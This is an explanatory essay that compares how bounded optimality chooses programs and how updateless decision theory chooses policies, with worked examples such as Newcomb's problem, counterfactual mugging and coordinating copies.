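# Choosing programs in bounded optimality and choosing policies in updateless decision theory

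## What does it mean to choose a program or a policy instead of an act?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between options when it is uncertain of their outcomes. An agent is anything that receives observations and acts on them, such as a person or a chess computer. The standard theories evaluate acts. They start from the agent's current situation, assign a number (a utility) to each possible outcome, and recommend the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

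Bounded optimality and updateless decision theory (UDT) both replace many separate choices of acts with a single choice made in advance. Bounded optimality, an idea that became current in artificial intelligence research in the mid-1980s, concerns which program a designer should install on a machine with limited speed and memory. UDT, which Wei Dai first described in 2009 on the forum LessWrong, concerns which policy an agent should follow, where a policy is a plan that covers every observation the agent might make.

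The difference matters most when the world contains a predictor, something whose behaviour depends on a forecast of what the agent will do. A predictor can respond to a plan that the agent never has to carry out, and a theory that scores only acts can't easily account for that response.

### Acts, policies and programs

Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows an agent the result, and then offers it a choice between a $10 bill and a $20 bill. The agent has two possible observations (heads or tails) and two possible acts (take the $10 or take the $20).

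An act is a single output in a single situation, such as taking the $20 after seeing heads. A policy assigns an act to each possible observation, including the one that does not occur. With two possible acts after each of two observations, there are four policies. The table gives each policy's average payoff with a fair coin. The last column covers a variant from LessWrong's entry on UDT, in which the person making the offer also simulates what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two acts differ.

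| Policy | After heads | After tails | Average payoff | Average payoff with the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| 2 | $10 | $20 | $15 | $0 |
| 3 | $20 | $10 | $15 | $0 |
| 4 | $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 |

In the plain game, the act "take the $20 after heads" is worth $20. In the variant, its value depends on the rest of the policy. It yields $20 as part of policy 4 and nothing as part of policy 3.

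The number of policies grows quickly with the number of histories of observations. If the coin is tossed twice and the agent must choose between two acts after each toss, there are six possible histories (two after the first toss, four after the second) and so 2⁶ = 64 policies. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian call a policy, or mapping from histories to acts, an "agent function" and stress that it is abstract, since it describes what an agent does but not how.

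A program is the code that does it, and many programs can produce the same policy. Policy 4 could come from any of these:

- a program that ignores the coin and always outputs "$20";
- a program that looks the coin up in a table with two rows, both of which read "$20";
- a program that works out the average payoff of all four policies and then follows the best one;
- a program that first simulates a million coin tosses, to no purpose, and then outputs "$20".

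Researchers in program synthesis, the field that builds software to search for programs automatically, call programs "observationally equivalent" if they produce the same outputs on the inputs in question; a search can save a great deal of work by discarding such duplicates (Solar-Lezama, 2018, *Introduction to Program Synthesis*). The equivalence covers only outputs. The four programs above differ in length and running time, and anyone who could read their code would see four different texts.

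Whether a program finishes in time depends on the machine that runs it. In Russell and Subramanian's definition, a machine, which they call an "architecture", is a fixed interpreter. At each time step it takes the program, the program's internal state and the latest observation, executes a finite number of instructions, and returns a new internal state and an act. If the program has not finished, the act may be a null act, meaning that the agent does nothing at that step. If the offer of the two bills lapses after one time step, the first program still collects $20, but the fourth is still running its simulated tosses. On this machine, the fourth program therefore produces a policy that is missing from the table, which is to take neither bill. On a much faster machine, the same code would produce policy 4.

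Running a program on a given machine produces exactly one policy, but different programs can produce the same policy, and some policies can't be produced by any program on that machine. Russell and Subramanian call a policy "feasible" for a machine if some program the machine can run produces the policy's actions at the times it specifies. This is stricter than computability, which requires only that some program would eventually give the right answer. Feasibility is also why they score programs, since a designer can't directly control acts or policies and can only decide what code to install. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the same machine can run would score higher in the environments the designer is building for.

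### Before the observation and after it

Policies and programs can both be judged ex ante, before any observation. The alternative is to observe first, update by conditioning one's prior beliefs on the observation, and then choose.

In most situations it makes no difference which of the two an agent does, and a little algebra shows why. Write π for a policy, o for an observation and π(o) for the act that the policy assigns to it. The expected utility of the policy is then

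EU(π) = Σₒ P(o) × EU(π(o), given o).

Each term of the sum contains only one of the policy's acts, so maximizing each term separately maximizes the total. An agent does this if it waits for o and then picks the best act given o.

The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that the payoff after a given observation does not depend on what the policy prescribes for other observations. The simulated coin toss violates this assumption. The second is that the probability of an observation, P(o), does not depend on the policy. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a case of blackmail in which this probability does depend on the policy. A researcher can predict what a wealthy artificial agent will do by examining its source code. The researcher has written a computer virus that, if released, will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the agent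 pays the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent would pay.

Once the virus is out, an agent that updates pays, because paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million or more. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. Evaluated before the release, a policy of paying loses $100 million and a policy of refusing loses nothing, because the researcher foresees the refusal and never makes the demand.

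Soares and Fallenstein conclude that wherever the two methods disagree, agents that choose policies do better. An agent that chooses among all policies can always select the one that responds to each observation as an updating agent would, but an updating agent cannot always imitate the best policy. Their conclusion holds when the agents are judged ex ante, but an agent that receives the demand because of the researcher's error loses at least $50 million more by refusing than by paying. They also grant that refusing to take one's own observation into account may seem strange.

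The pattern doesn't depend on source code either. LessWrong's entry describes Alice, who threatens to retaliate at some cost to herself if Bob steals from her. Once Bob has stolen, retaliating only adds to her losses. But if Bob steals only from people who won't retaliate, Alice does better if she is someone who would. An agent is "dynamically inconsistent" if it would want to commit in advance to one choice but prefers another when the time comes. UDT aims to remove this defect.

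An updateless agent does use what it observes, despite its name. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes an algorithm that first computes the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs, without using any input, and selects the best mapping. It then reads its input and returns the output that this mapping assigns to it. The observation therefore affects which output the agent returns, but not which mapping it selects.

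### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case involving a predictor is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced to philosophers. An agent may take an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000 ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. If it forecast one-boxing, it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box; otherwise it left the box empty. The agent knows all of this.

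| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. The forecast is in the past, so the theory recommends taking both boxes, which yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains.

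Evidential decision theory scores an act by the outcomes an agent should expect on learning that it had performed the act. One-boxing is strong evidence that the million is in the box, so the theory recommends it.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way the agent chooses. Evidential theory then values one-boxing at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing at 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Causal theory uses the same probability q that the million is there for both acts, so it values one-boxing at q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever q is. With these sums, evidential theory favors one-boxing at any accuracy above 50.05%, so the predictor need not be exceptionally accurate. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, make this point in general terms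 and argue that problems with the same structure are fairly common. Employers try to predict whether their employees are trustworthy, and someone with access to an artificial agent's source code could predict its behavior far more accurately than an employer can predict an employee's.

Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. Of the 931 responses to a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% favoured one-boxing. Critics of causal decision theory point out that one-boxers end up richer, and its defenders reply that the problem rewards irrationality.

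Unlike in the blackmail case, choosing a policy here is the same as choosing an act, because the agent sees the same two boxes whatever the forecast was and so has only one observation to respond to. The time of the choice does make a difference. If a designer installs a program before the predictor examines it, and the predictor is always right, a one-boxing program will earn $1,000,000 and a two-boxing program $1,000. Installing the one-boxing program is consistent with causal theory, because the installed program is then one of the causes of the forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a similar reconciliation, in which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance, although one-boxing itself remains irrational.

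### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

The designer in that example stands outside the problem and sees all of it. Most formal theories of rational agents place the agent outside its problem too. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and look for the presses that give the best result. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

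Demski and Garrabrant call such a model "dualistic". It is also called Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter, because the agent and its environment are distinct and affect each other only through observations and acts. Demski and Garrabrant's main example from AI theory is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which weighs every computable environment it might be in. AIXI is itself uncomputable, so it could not exist in any of the environments it reasons about.

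Emmy, the other character, is playing real life. She is an embedded agent: the world in which she acts also contains her and carries out her thinking. Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which agents like her differ from Alexei:

- they have no well-defined channels for input and output;
- they are smaller than their environment, so they cannot hold a full model of it;
- they can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
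- they consist of the same kind of parts as everything else.

It is hard to say what "choose" means for Emmy. Her act is itself a fact about the world, she will perform only one, and it is unclear what she should suppose would happen if she performed another. A world larger than the agent can also contain copies and simulations of it, and so predictors of its acts.

A strictly Cartesian model cannot contain a predictor like the one in Newcomb's problem. Everitt and colleagues explain that such a model assumes an agent can affect the environment only through its acts, and that the environment can learn nothing else about the agent. This is accurate enough for a program that plays chess, but Newcomb's predictor has information about the agent beyond its acts. The usual formula for expected utility in a Cartesian model, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, requires the probability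 of each outcome for each act, and in Newcomb's problem this could mean two things. It could be the probability of the outcome given the news that the agent performs the act, which gives the evidential answer, or the probability if an outside intervention set the act without changing the past, which gives the causal answer. Everitt and colleagues observe that Savage's formula therefore requires a description of the environment that already settles whether to act evidentially, causally or in some other way.

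The same gap can arise when a designer chooses programs. Suppose that two designers each want the best program for Newcomb's problem. One models the opaque box as part of the environment, with a fixed probability of containing the million, and finds that the best program takes both boxes. The other models the box's contents as depending on which program is installed, and finds that the best program takes only the opaque box. Both designers choose in advance and score every program correctly by their own models. They disagree because only the second model connects the program to the predictor. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about decision problems in general. To consider different agents in the same problem, they say, one must already have divided the world into an agent and a remainder with a hole where the agent goes, which they call "most of the work".

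Does a designer who chooses the best program in advance solve the problem of predictors, or assume it away when describing the environment?

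## How does bounded optimality choose a program?

Bounded optimality grew out of the practical difficulty that computation takes time and the world keeps changing while a machine computes. Russell and Subramanian, who don't discuss predictors, wanted a definition of rational behaviour that a real program could satisfy and that would be worth satisfying. They found that three older definitions each failed one of these requirements or the other.

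### Why not perfect, calculative or metalevel rationality?

Perfect rationality, the classical notion in economics and philosophy, requires an agent to maximize its expected utility at every instant, given what it has observed so far. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because working out the best act takes time and the agent would have to act before it had finished.

Calculative rationality is a weaker standard. A calculatively rational program eventually returns the act that would have been best when it started to deliberate. Such programs exist. For example, a chess program could search every line of play to the end of the game and then choose the best move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would lose on time in a tournament.

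In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary "type I" rationality from "type II" rationality, which maximizes expected utility after taking into account the time and effort spent deliberating. Russell and Subramanian call type II rationality "metalevel rationality". A chess program deliberates by expanding positions, which means looking at the moves that could follow them. If each move has a time limit, a type II rational program runs the sequence of expansions that leads to the best move, out of all those that finish in time.

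But picking that sequence is also a computation, often a harder one than choosing the move. Good proposed a fairly simple procedure for controlling the search in chess, but the procedure is far from optimal. Russell and Subramanian argue that nobody can justify such a procedure by looking at one decision, because some other sequence of expansions would have been better for that decision. Any justification has to cover all the positions the program will meet. They allow that Good may have meant something broader, and they note that type II rationality and bounded optimality coincide if the designer is building an agent for a single decision in a single situation.

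The economist Herbert Simon had also studied agents with limited powers of deliberation. His "satisficing" designs deliberate until they find a solution that reaches a preset aspiration level. Researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but the rest of the agent's design stayed fixed. Eric Horvitz came closer in 1987, when he used the term "bounded optimality" for optimizing the usefulness of computation under assumptions about expected problems and limits on reasoning resources. Russell and Subramanian then stated exactly what the designer chooses from, which is all the programs that a given machine can run.

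### The definitions

The first definition is the agent function, or policy, written f. If Oᵗ stands for the observations up to time t, the act at time t is

A(t) = f(Oᵗ).

For a chess player, f gives a move, or no move yet, for every sequence of positions and clock readings.

An environment E consists of a set of states, an initial state X(0) and two functions:

X(t+1) = f_e(A(t), X(t))

O(t) = f_p(X(t)).

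The transition function f_e maps the current act and state to the next state. The function f_p gives what the agent observes, which may be only part of the state. f_e does not take the program as an input, which becomes important once a predictor can read code. These environments are deterministic, but Russell and Subramanian say that none of their results depends significantly on this. An agent function and an environment together determine a complete history of states, written effects(f, E).

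Let I(t) be the internal state of a program l at time t. One time step on the machine M is then

⟨I(t+1), A(t)⟩ = M(l, I(t), O(t)).

Agent(l, M) is the agent function that l produces on M. If the program is slow, an act that follows an observation may be a response to something the program observed much earlier.

If L_M is the set of all programs that M can run, the feasible agent functions are

Feasible(M) = {f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M}.

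A utility function U assigns a number to each history of states. The value of a program is then

V(l, M, E) = U(effects(Agent(l, M), E)).

The program and the machine produce an agent function, the agent function and the environment produce a history, and the history has a utility. The utility depends on the program only through the agent function, so two programs that do the same things at the same times always get the same utility.

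A designer rarely knows exactly which environment the agent will face. The definition therefore uses a class of environments, **E**, with a prior probability p(E) for each member, and averages:

V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E).

A bounded-optimal program is one with the highest average:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all l in L_M.

The perfectly rational function f_opt maximizes the same quantity over all agent functions, feasible or not. It therefore scores at least as high as l_opt, but usually no program on M can implement it.

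Suppose the environments are tournament games against some population of grandmasters, and the machine is a personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. That is 2²⁶ bits, so the memory can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a small fraction of these programs play legal chess. Because the number of programs is finite, at least one must have the best expected result. Russell and Subramanian could not say which, and the definition does not account for the effort of finding it.

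In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) presents this guarantee as the purpose of bounded optimality, because he wanted a definition of intelligence that necessarily has a solution. In the 1995 paper, f_opt was a persuasive specification that real machines could not meet. Russell goes further in 2017, saying that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system and that one can ask only which configuration does best on average. In *Computational Rationality*, Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) apply bounded optimality to human psychology but retain the notion of rational action. They say a bounded agent should do whatever the best program for its machine would do.

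### An example with a deadline

Russell and Subramanian work out the best program for a very simple machine. The machine has a stock of decision rules, each of which takes a fixed time to run and then recommends an act of a certain expected quality. A program is a list of rules, which the machine runs in order. When the deadline arrives, a signal interrupts the machine, and it performs the best act recommended so far.

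There are three rules:

- r₁ has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds;
- r₂ has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds;
- r₃ has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds.

The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. Take the program that runs all three rules in order. The first finishes after 2 seconds and the second after 7. The third would finish after 14 seconds, when the deadline has certainly passed. With probability 0.2 the deadline arrives before any rule has finished, and the program earns nothing. With probability 0.5 it arrives between 2 and 7 seconds, and the program earns 0.2. With probability 0.3 it arrives after 7 seconds, and the program earns 0.5. The value is

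0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The same method gives the value of every other program that runs the rules in order of quality.

| Program | Rules finish after | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 2 s | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| r₂ | 5 s | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| r₃ | 7 s | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| r₁, r₂ | 2 s, 7 s | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| r₁, r₃ | 2 s, 9 s | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| r₂, r₃ | 5 s, too late | 0.25 |
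| r₁, r₂, r₃ | 2 s, 7 s, too late | 0.25 |

Four programs tie for the best score, 0.25. A designer who looked only at the quality of the recommendations would instead install r₃ and score 0.21. An agent function that gave r₃'s recommendation at time 0 would score 0.7, but it isn't feasible on this machine.

The best program changes with the machine. If the machine were twice as fast, r₃ alone would finish after 3.5 seconds and score 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, while r₁ followed by r₂ would score only 0.375. The best program also changes with the prior. On the original machine, if the deadline were certain to fall at 8 seconds, r₃ alone would score 0.7 and r₁ followed by r₂ would score 0.5. Russell and Subramanian prove that when the deadline is known, the designer needs only one rule, the best of those that finish in time, so a list of several rules can help only when the deadline is uncertain.

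They also simulated a machine that sorts mail by reading zip codes and has until the next letter arrives to sort each one. The program could use 40 neural networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed accuracy rises with running time along a fixed curve. At the best rate of about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks achieved about 7% more utility per second than the best single network on the same hardware. This figure depends on the assumed curve, since they did not test a real sorter.

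### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Because a small change in the machine can change the best program, Russell and Subramanian also define a looser property. They model it on complexity theory, the branch of computer science that compares algorithms by how fast their running times grow and ignores constant factors. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal (ABO) if, for some constant k, it does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any other program does on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. In symbols, there are constants k and n₀ such that

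V*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, **E**)

for every program l′ and every n greater than n₀. Here n measures the complexity of an environment, V* is a program's lowest value in any environment of that complexity, and kM is the faster machine. There is a matching version for memory. An ABO program is basically on the right lines and needs only better hardware.

ABO also lets the designer do without part of the prior, namely the probabilities of the different deadlines, provided that a signal announces the deadline when it comes. Russell and Subramanian construct a "universal" program that runs, one after another, the best programs for known deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. With the three rules above, it does nothing at first, then runs r₁, r₁ again, and r₃. On a machine four times faster, r₃'s recommendation is ready after 2.75 seconds, and whenever the deadline falls, the universal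 program does at least as well as r₁ followed by r₂ on the original machine. The result covers only uncertainty about timing, and the ranking of the acts has to stay the same.

### Parallels in ethics and game theory

Russell and Subramanian point out that philosophers had already moved from judging acts to judging general rules. Act utilitarianism judges each act by its consequences, while rule utilitarianism judges rules by the consequences of following them and then judges acts by the rules. Philosophers made this move mainly because they were troubled by conflicts between what is rational for an individual and what is rational for a society, rather than because the best act is hard to compute. Some later asked, though, whether people of average intelligence could understand and use a given moral rule.

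They find a closer match in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1986 discussion of how a philosophy department should select its PhD students. He concluded that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating, and they expect the same of bounded-optimal programs. Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, give a biological example. Their mathematical analysis indicates that under natural physiological limits the best design for a brain can contain internal conflict, even though such conflict looks like a defect.

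The parallel from game theory concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players can cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Suppose they play a fixed number of rounds and know the number. Neither has any reason to cooperate in the last round, so cooperating in the round before it can't earn a reward either, and the argument runs back to the first round. For players with unlimited computing power, the only equilibrium is to defect throughout. (In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.)

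In 1985 Abraham Neyman obtained a different result for finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. If each player's number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which the players essentially cooperate. In the simplest case, the limit helps because an automaton with very few states can't count the rounds, so it can't save its defection for the last one. Russell and Subramanian regard this as a bounded optimality result with a limit on memory instead of speed, and they say that the shift from selecting actions to selecting programs makes it possible. The players in Neyman's game respond only to each other's moves and don't read each other's programs.

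### What the definition takes as given

Lewis and colleagues describe the search for l_opt as an "optimal program problem" with three inputs: a machine, an environment and a utility function. Once the machine is fixed, the answer depends on four things that the definition does not supply:

- The class of environments. The best chess program against grandmasters may not be the best against beginners. Lewis and colleagues give the example of human forgetting, which may be optimal in an environment where old information is less and less likely to be needed, but can look like a fault in an experiment with different statistics.
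- The prior over those environments. Nothing in the definition tests whether p(E) is accurate. Russell and Subramanian show that a learning algorithm can estimate the quality of the rules from experience, with a limit on the resulting loss, but they assume that the distribution of new episodes stays the same. They acknowledge that an agent's own learning may alter that distribution, and that little is known about such cases.
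- The utility function. Russell and Subramanian place it outside both the agent and the environment, as a statement of the problem that the designer has to solve. The program need not represent it anywhere.
- A designer who stands outside. Somebody has to specify **E**, p and U, compare the programs and install the winner, and this person appears in none of the environments. Lewis and colleagues likewise treat the optimization as a tool of the theorist, not as something the agent does.

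## How does updateless decision theory choose a policy?

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the forum post that introduced UDT, starts from the position of the agent's own decision algorithm, whereas the designer in bounded optimality looks at the agent from outside. The algorithm can read its source code, S, and a string of bits, X, which contains all of its memories and sensory data, and it has to return an output, Y. Dai is asking which code S ought to be, so "run S" doesn't answer the question of how the algorithm should choose Y.

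### World programs and logical dependence

Dai compares outputs by asking what would follow if S returned Y instead of Z on input X. Most directly, every program that calls S with input X would receive Y. Anyone who knows the rest of such a program can work out how its later steps would differ.

S's output also has what Dai calls "logical consequences" for some programs that never call S. Suppose a program calls S′, which has different code but always gives the same output as S on the same input. If S returns Y, then S′ must return Y too, although neither causes the other, just as two calculators of different makes must both show 56 for 7 × 8. The dependence can also be partial, for example if S′ returns only the first bit of S's output or agrees with S on only some inputs.

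Dai treats the universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. An agent's preferences about the world then become preferences about execution histories, which are full records of what happens when such a world program runs. A world program can run S more than once, for instance in the agent's head and in a predictor's simulation.

The agent may not know which program its universe is, so Dai gives S a list of candidates, P₁, P₂ and so on, and a utility function over their combined execution histories. If the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in another, the utility function reduces to a weight for each program and a utility for each history. The weights serve as a prior, and S never revises them.

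S usually can't prove what would follow from each possible output, so Dai assumes that S has a subroutine called a "mathematical intuition". For each output that S might return, this subroutine assigns probabilities to the combined execution histories. S then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the effect of logical dependence with two identical deterministic agents that play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal reasoner treats the probability p that its opponent cooperates as fixed, so it values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, and it defects. A UDT agent considers what would happen under each possible output of the algorithm that both agents run. Both would get 2 if the algorithm returned "cooperate" and 1 if it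 returned "defect", so the UDT agent cooperates, although it cares only about its own payoff.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced the problem most closely associated with UDT. Omega, an honest being that can predict what people will do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands one way, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands the other way, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 when asked. The agent first hears of the game when Omega asks for the money, so it had no chance to commit beforehand to paying, for example by signing a contract with a penalty for refusing.

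In Dai's version, Omega asks for the money after heads and the agent starts with $100. The world program amounts to this:

- Set the balance to $100.
- If the coin lands heads, run S on the input "heads". If S returns "pay", subtract $100.
- If the coin lands tails, run Omega's prediction of what S would return on "heads". If the prediction is "pay", add $10,000.

If Omega always predicts correctly, the balances are as follows.

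| Output of S on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Before the coin flip, paying has an expected value $4,950 higher than refusing. An agent that updates on heads ignores the tails column, compares losing $0 with losing $100, and refuses. A UDT agent still weights each column by one half after seeing heads, so it pays. S never runs in the tails world, and its output matters there only because Omega's prediction depends logically on it.

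Paying can be the better policy even if Omega isn't very accurate. It costs $100 in one column and raises the chance of receiving $10,000 in the other, and the two columns have equal weight. So paying is better if it makes Omega more than one percentage point more likely to predict payment.

Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory both refuse to pay once the coin has landed, but according to LessWrong's entry on UDT, they differ in when they would commit to paying beforehand. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by scanning and simulating the agent. A causal agent will commit before the scan, because the commitment then affects the simulation, but will refuse after the scan even if the coin is still in the air. An evidential agent will commit at any time before it sees the result if it considers its own decision strongly correlated with the simulation's. The entry also notes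 that an agent that thinks it might itself be the simulation can have a reason to pay under either theory.

Nesov concedes that paying seems absurd to someone who has already lost the toss and can no longer receive the $10,000. He leaves readers to decide whether giving up the $100 counts as winning. One reader replied by proposing "No-mega", a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega gains (1 − p) × $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing gains p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%.

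Defenders of paying answered that once Omega has appeared, the agent knows which being it faces. Another reader objected that an updateless agent cannot use this knowledge to revise its prior. The defenders can still say that a prior should give Omega more weight than a being invented to cancel Omega out. But they would then be conceding that the case for paying depends on the prior, and a UDT agent with a bad prior will keep acting on it whatever it sees.

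### When updating gives the same answer

Dai uses an urn of five red and five white balls to show how UDT can learn from experience without updating. An agent draws the balls one at a time without replacing them, and before each draw it states a probability that the ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The world program runs S on the list of colours drawn so far, and the agent wants the highest average score over all 10! orders in which the balls could come out.

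The prediction that S makes after one red ball affects the score only in orders that begin with red, so S can ignore the other orders without setting their probability to zero. The second ball is also red in 4/9 of the orders that begin with red, so the average logarithmic score is highest if S assigns red a probability of 4/9. A Bayesian who updated on the first ball would give the same answer.

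AlephNeil's LessWrong post *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) uses game trees to show when updating and UDT can choose different policies. An ordinary one-player tree has points where the player acts and points where chance decides what happens next. If the player never forgets anything, it can find the best policy by updating at each point and working backwards from the end of the game. AlephNeil then adds a third kind of point, where what happens next depends on the player's strategy for some situation, even if the player never reaches that situation. Omega's prediction is a point of this kind, and updating can fail to find the best policy in any tree that contains one.

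AlephNeil argues that a decision by the player can replace Omega's prediction. In the resulting game, the player decides whether to "pay" without knowing how the coin landed. Paying costs $100 if it landed heads and earns $10,000 if it landed tails, so the player should obviously pay. AlephNeil considers the two games equivalent for anyone who believes that a person does not differ in principle from an automaton that functions identically, and that the other outcomes of a random event are as real as the one observed. Someone who rejects those premises can agree to pay in the easier game and still refuse to pay Omega.

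Whoever draws the tree must also decide which correlations to include. In the "smoking lesion" problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Smokers therefore get cancer more often, just as two-boxers more often find an empty box. AlephNeil treats the lesion as a chance event that does not depend on S, because Omega responds to the agent's code, whereas the lesion interferes with the code before the agent has any control over it. UDT therefore recommends smoking for those who enjoy it. One reader praised the post but thought that recasting the problem this way looked like cheating.

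### The two copies

Dai's first version of the theory, now called UDT1, receives an input and looks for the best output for that input alone, without comparing whole policies. Dai had assumed that the best policy would still result, because the algorithm takes into account its logical connections to its other instances. In February 2010 he described a case in which this assumption seems to fail.

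Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and must choose A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

Suppose copy 1 runs UDT1. It has to consider what its choosing A would imply about copy 2:

- If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B. Copy 1 expects nothing from either choice, although $10 is there to be had.
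- If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A. Both choices now seem to be worth $10, so copy 1 may as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, and they get nothing.

The repaired version, UDT1.1, compares complete maps from inputs to outputs, as the first section described. Here there are four.

| Map | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Total payoff |
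|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | A | A | $0 |
| f₂ | A | B | $20 |
| f₃ | B | A | $20 |
| f₄ | B | B | $0 |

Two maps tie for first place. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way, for example by taking the map that comes first alphabetically. Each chooses f₂ and only then looks up its own number. Copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

The first section's problem, with the $10 and $20 bills and the simulation of the other coin toss, shows a milder form of the same defect. According to LessWrong, UDT1 may take the $10, depending on its prior. If it treats its act after the other toss as independent of its present act, and thinks it would take the $10 there with probability above 2/3, it expects to do better by taking the $10 now too. If it holds the same belief after either toss, it always takes the $10, which makes the belief true, whereas UDT1.1 takes the $20.

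Dai's repair works easily when all the instances share the same code and the same preferences. It does not specify how agents with different code and conflicting preferences should coordinate. It also takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs, so versions of UDT for limited reasoners have to avoid comparing every map.

Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea of choosing whole policies to the philosopher David Gauthier, who advocated it in 1994, and mention that Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Dai's in 2010. They also credit the other half of UDT, the logical dependence between computations, to independent work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Wolfgang Spohn.

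### McAllister's formula

McAllister states both versions in a common notation. Let E stand for one possible combination of execution histories, with one history for each world program, and let U(E) be its utility. In UDT1, the mathematical intuition is a function M(X, Y, E), which gives the probability of E if the algorithm returns Y on input X. The algorithm calculates

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over all E,

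and returns the Y with the highest value. In UDT1.1, M takes a whole map f from inputs to outputs in place of a single input and output:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over all E.

The algorithm finds the map f* that maximizes EU(f) and returns f*(X) on input X. If it stores f*, it never has to calculate another expected utility.

In counterfactual mugging there are two world programs, one for each result of the toss, and U(E) is half the balance in the heads world plus half the balance in the tails world. The weights of one half are therefore part of U. M deals only with the question of what Omega's prediction program would return. Suppose M gives a probability of 90% that the prediction is correct, whichever map the agent implements. A map that pays on heads is then worth

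0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × ($100 + 0.9 × $10,000) = $4,550,

and a map that refuses is worth

0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × ($100 + 0.1 × $10,000) = $600.

The notation also shows that UDT1 can win the game with a suitable M, which weakens the case against it. Suppose that on input 1, M assigns probability 1 to copy 2 choosing B, and that on input 2, it assigns probability 1 to copy 1 choosing A. Copy 1 then chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and both predictions are correct. But whoever wrote this M had to work out a winning pair of choices first, and with a different M, UDT1 could make any choice at all. UDT1.1 finds the winning pair by comparing the maps, and needs M to supply only the obvious fact that two copies that implement f₂ will choose A and B.

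### The defined part and the placeholder

UDT1.1's formula determines the best policy, apart from ties, given the possible inputs and outputs, the maps to compare, the execution histories, U and M. McAllister specifies what M takes in and returns, and requires its probabilities to add up to 1, but doesn't specify how to compute them. The formalism also doesn't specify whether M can read the source code of the world programs.

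Dai calls reasoning under mathematical uncertainty an open problem, and he describes using expected utility to handle it as a "temporary placeholder". He says it is also an open problem how to translate a person's preferences about the physical universe faithfully into preferences about programs.

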